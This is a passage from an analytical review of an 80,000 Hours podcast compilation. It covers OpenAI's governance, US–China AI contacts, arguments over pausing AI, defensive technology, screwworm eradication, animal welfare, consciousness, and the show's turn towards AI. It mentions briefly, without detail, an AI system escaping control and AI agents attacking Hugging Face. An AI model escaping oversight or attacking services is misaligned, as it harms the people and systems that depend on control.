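Chan Loui had also predicted that California's attorney general would protect the charity's assets and want OpenAI to stay in the state. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions on both points, as well as a promise to prioritise safety. She also worried about who would tell the public that AGI had arrived, since OpenAI has a financial reason to deny it. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would check any declaration by OpenAI that it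 had reached AGI, which partly addresses her worry but can't do much if OpenAI stays silent.

It is unclear whether the foundation will use its power. It and the company began with almost the same people on their boards, so it is hard to imagine one overruling the other. The state's suit of November 2026 names both as defendants and alleges that OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety. If the state proves this, the non-profit will have kept control of OpenAI without getting the protection that made control worth more than $80 billion.

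### Common ground with China

Sihao Huang, an AI policy researcher, wanted China to set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in countries such as the United States and Britain. It could be part of one of China's technology ministries and give foreign officials someone to deal with. He also wanted Chinese companies to sign commitments on testing and outside evaluation, and Western governments to look for Chinese rules worth adopting in return, an exchange he summed up as "we do more safety, you do more safety". Over the longer term he cared most about lasting contacts, because relations are volatile and officials need to know whom to call when something goes wrong.

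Part of this happened quickly. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and two months later Chinese researchers and institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in talks with the institutes. The association is a network of existing organisations, however, and has less authority than the ministry body Huang had in mind. In 2025, Britain and the United States also took "safety" out of the names of their own institutes, the bodies China was supposed to match.

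The United States and China have made more progress on setting up contacts than on making commitments. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is close to what Huang meant by knowing whom to call. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement included this.

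### When to slow down

Carl Shulman signed neither of the two famous open letters on AI in 2023, but says he would have supported only the second. The first called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The second compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He gives a step-by-step case against pausing early:

1. The value of a pause depends on what people can do during it. Extra time helps most when AI is powerful and changing fast.
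2. AI will change fastest once it can automate AI research. At that point, having six months instead of two to make a system safe could decide whether it escapes control.
3. Political will is limited. Clear evidence of spectacular abilities would increase it, but a pause now might use up the chance of one later.
4. If only the cautious pause, the careless gain ground. This applies to companies and to countries, and a pause that covers only training lets those outside it keep building chip factories and data centres.

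He concludes that an early pause could make the later race closer, leaving the leader less time to be careful. He would most like an international deal that regulates the pace of change around the time AI automates AI research. His second choice is a race between large blocs in which one has a comfortable lead, and he considers a close race between companies the worst outcome.

Supporters of a pause can accept the first two steps and still disagree, because Shulman's plan requires someone to recognise the right moment and act quickly. Companies can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they will hold much of the relevant evidence. Calvin's point about legislation applies here too. If a bill takes a year and the decisive period lasts a few months, governments need rules and institutions in place beforehand, and an early pause would help them build and test these. Political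 will may also grow once a pause has been tried, as officials learn how to check compliance and companies find that they survive.

The fourth step is a strong argument against a voluntary pause by a few companies, but a weaker one against the first letter's proposal, which was for all AI laboratories to stop and for governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't. A moratorium in one country would still help its foreign rivals, so the argument depends on whether an international deal is possible. Shulman's case is a better argument against a small, early pause than against preparing now for a large one.

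The main proposals of 2026 combine the two positions. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the tools for slowing down to be ready before anyone had to use them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went into more detail in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would come at almost exactly the point where Shulman wanted one. It is shorter than the extra four months in Shulman's example, but companies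 would have to repeat it for each such model.

A law would bind careless American companies along with careful ones, which addresses half of Shulman's fourth step. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and the talks in Shenzhen produced no published limit on how fast either country may go. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones, so the suspicion is reasonable, but a waiting period triggered by a much stronger model would mostly delay the leading companies. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on capability instead, which led to the dispute over perplexity.

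### Technology that favours defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather change which technologies people build than restrain someone, as all the proposals above do. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, because he thinks free societies do better where attack is hard. He calls this approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and the "d" can also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential.

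His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its liberal government while Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it. He also cites the historian Sarah Paine's theory that sea powers such as Britain tend towards trade and openness, while people on an open steppe must conquer or be conquered. Technology could make the rest of the world easier to defend, as mountains do. Safety from attack may help a free society survive, but it can protect a local tyrant just as well. Afghanistan is mountainous too and has rarely had a liberal government, so geography can't be the whole explanation.

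Buterin has doubts about military technology, the most obvious use of his idea. He admires how Ukraine, with hardly any navy, destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet at little cost. But someone who builds weapons because of Ukraine may find a year later that public attention has moved to the war in Gaza, and Buterin doesn't trust any one country to remain both good and dominant.

He prefers technologies that help people survive. Starlink, the satellite internet service, keeps people online when cables and masts fail. He wants a "Starlink of electricity", with independent solar power in every village, and equivalents for food and perhaps vaccines. He argues that broken supply chains would kill more people in a nuclear war than blast and radiation, so local production could save many lives.

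But Starlink is an awkward model for decentralisation because one company runs it. In 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend coverage to help a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Users relied less on local cables but more on Musk. Village solar panels avoid this problem because nobody can switch them all off remotely.

AI has since made the same trade-off more pressing in computer security, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected technology companies and open-source developers so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. This head start favours defence, as Buterin wants, but it relies on one company to choose the defenders.

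## Animals, consciousness and the show's turn towards AI

Kevin Esvelt makes the boldest claim outside the AI clips. He argues that wiping out one species of fly would do more for animals than ending factory farming tomorrow.

### Screwworms and factory farms

The New World screwworm lays its eggs in the open wounds of mammals and birds, even wounds as small as a tick bite. The larvae drill into the living flesh and eat it. Doctors give infested people morphine before cutting the larvae out, which Esvelt cites as evidence of how painful the infestation is.

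The United States cleared the screwworm fly from North America by releasing sterile flies, which mate with wild ones and leave no offspring. Esvelt says South America has too many of the flies for this to work. He instead proposes a gene drive, an engineered gene that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit. It can spread through a whole population even if it makes some flies infertile.

His comparison, in the transcript from 80,000 Hours, comes down to two multiplications:

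| | Animals per year | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eaten alive by screwworms | 10⁹ | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Factory-farmed broiler chickens and pigs | 10¹¹ | 100 | 10¹³ |

Esvelt bases the million years on the typical lifetime of an insect species, which he puts at several million years. He concludes that the screwworm matters more unless a farmed chicken's life is 100 times worse than being eaten alive.

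This result depends entirely on comparing different lengths of time. Farms raise 100 times as many animals each year as the screwworm attacks, so over equal periods, being eaten alive would have to be 100 times worse than a farmed life for the two to matter equally. Esvelt assumes that factory farming will last only another century, but that unless we act, nobody will eradicate the fly for a million years. If someone would otherwise eradicate it 100 years from now, acting today spares 10¹¹ animals, or 1% of the number farmed over that century.

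Part of the argument could still hold, because human extinction would end factory farming but not the screwworm. If there is a 1% chance that nobody ever eradicates the fly and it lasts another million years, the expected number of victims is 10¹³, the same as for farming. Someone who takes human extinction seriously therefore can't simply dismiss Esvelt's conclusion, although it depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

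Esvelt also leaves out some questions that other guests raise. Cameron Meyer Shorb wants to vaccinate wild animals against rabies by scattering bait, as Finland did for foxes and raccoon dogs, but would first check what the survivors die of instead and whether their numbers grow. The same questions apply to animals saved from screwworms. Shorb also prefers to target viruses, because a parasite might be sentient. If screwworm maggots can suffer or enjoy feeding, their welfare should count too. Meghan Barrett thinks insects are likely enough to be sentient that she gave up most of her neuroscience research to work on the welfare of farmed ones, though she isn't sure that any species is.

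In the 2023 interview, Esvelt said that a "living wall" of sterile flies in southern Panama kept the screwworm out of North America. That wall has since failed. Mexico reported a case in November 2024, a month before the compilation came out. By April 2026 an official case list, *Current Status of New World Screwworm* (2026), included cattle, pigs and horses in Tamaulipas, which borders Texas. In June the US government's animal health service, USDA APHIS (2026), confirmed larvae in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* (Kite, 2026) reported 128 confirmed cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November. At the end of that month the fly was still spreading and sterile flies were in short supply, according to *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026).

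The outbreak strengthens Esvelt's practical case for eradication, because a barrier needs permanent upkeep and eradication doesn't. But it also gives ranchers and governments a strong financial reason to get rid of the fly, which makes it less plausible that screwworms will be around for another million years.

### How much a chicken's pain counts

Esvelt's "100 times worse" is a comparison between the experiences of different animals, and Bob Fischer has tried to make such comparisons systematically. His Moral Weight Project estimates species' welfare ranges, meaning the distance between the best and the worst that an individual's life can go at a given moment. The estimates are most useful to hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Rodriguez asks whether anyone else should care about them. Fischer answers with a thought experiment called Tortured Tim:

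1. Tim has as much as anyone could have of every good apart from pleasure, including friends, achievements and knowledge.
2. He is being tortured, and is in as much pain as he can be.
3. At that moment, his life is bad on balance.
4. So the other goods at their best can't outweigh pain at its worst, and they don't make up a larger part of the welfare range than pleasure and pain do.

The last step overlooks two parts of a welfare range that Tim's case doesn't cover, the greatest pleasure and the worst bads other than pain, such as betrayal or complete failure. Suppose the worst pain counts for 100 and Tim's friendships, achievements and knowledge count for just under 100. If the other bads can also reach nearly 100, then everything apart from pleasure and pain makes up about half the range when the greatest pleasure is worth 100, and about two-thirds when it is worth almost nothing. The argument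 therefore still sets a limit, though a looser one than Fischer's.

People disagree most about the third step. Fischer recalls a man at one of his talks who found it obvious that Tim's life was "one of the better lives". Rodriguez wonders whether some torture victims would still rather live, for the sake of their families or because they value life itself. But a person can want to go on living and still be very badly off now, so her example is a weaker objection than it seems.

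Fischer has no decisive answer to the man at the talk and doesn't think his view is crazy. He makes a weaker claim instead, that you can still learn something about chickens from the project unless you think the other goods matter about 100 times as much as pleasure and pain. A rough calculation supports this. If chickens have only pleasure and pain, and other goods make up two-thirds of the human range, then a chicken's weight relative to a person is a third of what a hedonist would assign. If the other goods matter 100 times as much as pleasure and pain, it is about a hundredth. Farms raise tens of billions of chickens each year, so a third of the hedonist's figure still adds up to a great deal.

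Lewis Bollard adds that pain may even be worse for a less intelligent animal, because it can't imagine the pain ending. He once looked for a philosophical defence of factory farming and found only a book by Roger Scruton, who defended eating meat but called factory farming indefensible in the preface.

### Minds made of other minds

Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether a conscious being could have conscious parts. He has argued that if consciousness comes from the way matter processes information, as many materialists believe, the United States might be conscious. One way to avoid that conclusion is to accept what he calls the anti-nesting principle, that no conscious thing can be made of other conscious things.

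He tests the principle on invented aliens, the Antarean antheads. They look like woolly mammoths, trade metals with us, discuss philosophy and sometimes marry humans. After 20 years we discover that their heads and humps contain a million insects, each perhaps with experiences of its own. An anthead has opinions about Shakespeare, though none of its insects does. Schwitzgebel expects us to go on thinking that the anthead is conscious, and if it is, the principle is false.

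Rodriguez can't see how small exchanges between ants could add up to a mind. Schwitzgebel replies that opponents of materialism say the same about neurons, so a materialist who accepts that neurons can add up to a mind needs another reason to rule out ants. His argument removes an easy reason for denying that the United States is conscious, but it doesn't show that the country is conscious, since it may not process information in the right way.

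Peter Godfrey-Smith has a possible further reason, although he is talking about uploading human minds to computers. He thinks experience depends partly on a system's organisation, which different kinds of hardware could reproduce. Individual neurons make other neurons fire or stop them from firing, and a computer can imitate that network fairly well. But slower and faster electrical rhythms also spread across much of the brain, and he suspects they help give us a single, unified point of view. An ordinary computer can represent these rhythms in a program without physically having them. He allows that someone might one day build hardware that has them, and he is more confident that people ignore the rhythms when they discuss uploading than that uploading is impossible.

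A functionalist, who thinks that a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, could say that the rhythms matter only because they affect which neurons fire and when. A program that reproduced those effects would produce an upload that remembered, argued and described its unified experience exactly as the original person would. Godfrey-Smith could answer that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A simulated calculation is still a calculation, however, and the two sides disagree about whether experience is more like a storm or a calculation. Asking the upload wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would give the same answer either way.

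Both positions have an awkward consequence. If an anthead's insects don't produce anything like brain rhythms, Godfrey-Smith has to doubt that the anthead feels anything, even though it has opinions about Shakespeare. A functionalist has to take seriously the idea that the United States is conscious.

Jonathan Birch cites cases in which experts wrongly denied that someone was conscious. In 1994 an influential medical task force stated that patients in a vegetative state could not feel pain. Kate Bainbridge's doctors believed she was in that state and treated her as if she needed no pain relief, but she later recovered and wrote about the experience. Adrian Owen's research group asked other patients to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around their house for "no", and brain scans picked up clear answers from some of them. Birch wants doctors to err on the side of caution.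 His best evidence comes from people who recovered and could describe what happened, which chickens cannot do. Anil Seth's clip is about ordinary perception, which he describes as the brain's best guess. For example, white paper looks white indoors and outdoors, even though different light reaches the eye.

### The other subjects

Two of the remaining clips use arithmetic that a listener can check. Dean Spears's programme treated 11.5 small newborns a week for about $5,000, or roughly $430 each. If it saves one baby in ten, it costs about $4,300 per life saved. That rate is Spears's own rough estimate, which he considers cautious, and the result depends heavily on it. Zach Weinersmith says a solar panel in space might produce ten times as much power as one on the ground. But at about $2,000 per kilogram, launching a 20-kilogram panel would cost $40,000, far more than ten panels cost on Earth.

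Annie Jacobsen's evidence that nuclear war always escalates is weaker. She relies on one participant's account of a 1983 war game, because censors blacked out 98% of the released document. Elizabeth Cox cites a study in which mentions of the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in The New York Times were the third-strongest predictor of changes in American concern about climate change. But newspapers also write more about a climate film when their readers are already worried about the climate.

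Three guests discuss evolution or animal behaviour. Randy Nesse thinks people with real moral feelings had an evolutionary advantage because others chose them as friends and partners. Hugo Mercier argues that if listeners had been easy to fool, they would have evolved to stop listening. Sébastien Moro describes how cleaner wrasses, which are small reef fish, tried to rub a mark off themselves after seeing it in a photograph of their own face, but not after seeing it on another fish.

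In medicine, Rachel Glennerster proposes prizes for showing that a cheap old drug treats a new disease. Laura Deming is surprised by how many odd interventions make mice live longer, and Venki Ramakrishnan points out that nobody has frozen and revived even a mouse. The remaining clips, apart from Nevo's on computer security, are about work, personal rules and movements. Emily Oster thinks unequal pay for the same job explains only a small part of the gender pay gap, and Sarah Eustis-Guthrie recalls waking at night already thinking about her charity. Spencer Greenberg has a rule that he won't avoid valuable things just because they feel awkward, and Nate Silver would divide effective altruism into colour-coded teams.

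### How much of the compilation is about AI

The clips last 167 minutes in total. Using the same groups as in the list of clips above, and rounding to the nearest minute, they divide as follows:

| Subject | Clips | Minutes | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 13 | 61 | 36% |
| Animals | 6 | 27 | 16% |
| Consciousness | 4 | 20 | 12% |
| Other | 14 | 60 | 36% |

The borderline cases don't change AI's share much. Including Nevo, whose full interview was about stolen AI models, raises it to 64 minutes (38%). Leaving out Nevo, Buterin and Goldberg lowers it to 51 minutes (30%).

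The previous year's compilation, *2023 Mega-highlights Extravaganza*, had 32 clips. 80,000 Hours' *Special podcast holiday release* names nine of them, and two are about AI: Tom Davidson on how quickly it might take off and Jan Leike on whether ChatGPT's release made extinction more likely. AI was about as prominent in Wiblin's 2024 preview. The team probably picks its teasers for variety, so they can't show the whole year's mix of topics, but they give no sign of a big shift between 2023 and 2024.

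The 2025 compilation, which 80,000 Hours posted on 30 December 2025, is very different. Going by the clip titles in the transcript, 17 of its 22 clips (77%) are about AI. These take up about 70% of the running time, because the other five clips are longer on average. Those five are about American power in Asia, the House of Lords, biological threats, opposition to new housing, and how medicine treats pregnancy. No clip is mainly about animals, although Holden Karnofsky draws lessons for AI regulation from farm-animal campaigns. The clip closest to the previous year's clips on consciousness is Kyle Fish's, about what happens when two copies of the AI model Claude talk to each other.

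### The change of strategy

In March 2025, between the two compilations, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence events before laws and norms settled. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so it presented this as a change of focus rather than values.

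Existing material would stay online, but 80,000 Hours was "hugely raising" its bar for new work on other topics. It would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, rather than by how closely it related to AI. An episode on pandemics could meet that bar, as could one on another subject if the guest drew a large enough audience. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours also noted that its careers advisers already prioritised AI, "whereas the podcast has been covering a variety of topics". The 2024 compilation reflects that variety, and the podcast would have to change more than the advisers did.

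The show moved quickly towards AI. In late 2025, Hutchinson expected around 80% of episodes to be about AI "for the foreseeable future", close to the proportion in that year's compilation.

Many of the listeners who replied were unhappy. One had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the change. Another, who works in AI and cares about safety, found the AI episodes repetitive. A third said that friends who were tired of AI might have come for a three-hour episode on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. This last complaint is the hardest for 80,000 Hours to set aside, because it is a reason to cover other topics even if AI matters most. Others asked for guests who doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI, or for people from outside the small, mostly Western group that dominates the subject.

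One member of the team answered that a less interesting show might still do more good if it gave useful information to people who already work on AI, and that YouTube could recommend a familiar argument to viewers who had never heard it. But the same person agreed that the show had "swung too far away from what people like about the show" and promised more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics. A listener in Hutchinson's thread wrote that they still use ideas from Glennerster's interview. The team replied that it would probably still make episodes like that, but less often.

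The audience figures partly support the YouTube argument. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported about 375,000 hours of listening and watching in 2024 and an annual rate of 560,000 by June 2025. YouTube's share rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. But the show began putting video first in late 2024, so the growth may be due more to video than to the turn towards AI. 80,000 Hours also warned that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than the rest of the audience.

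There is little sign that the show has since moved back. TuneIn lists 20 episodes from 31 March to 6 August 2026, and 15 or 16 of them are about AI, judging by their titles. The exceptions include a compilation on global health, an episode on intergalactic war, and Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world. In November 2026, the eight newest episodes on Apple Podcasts were all about AI, after a year in which AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and solved famous mathematical problems. The show now advertises "the most important conversations about artificial intelligence you won't hear anywhere else", though 80,000 Hours' own page for the podcast still has the older description further down, which mentions conversations about "the world's most pressing problems".
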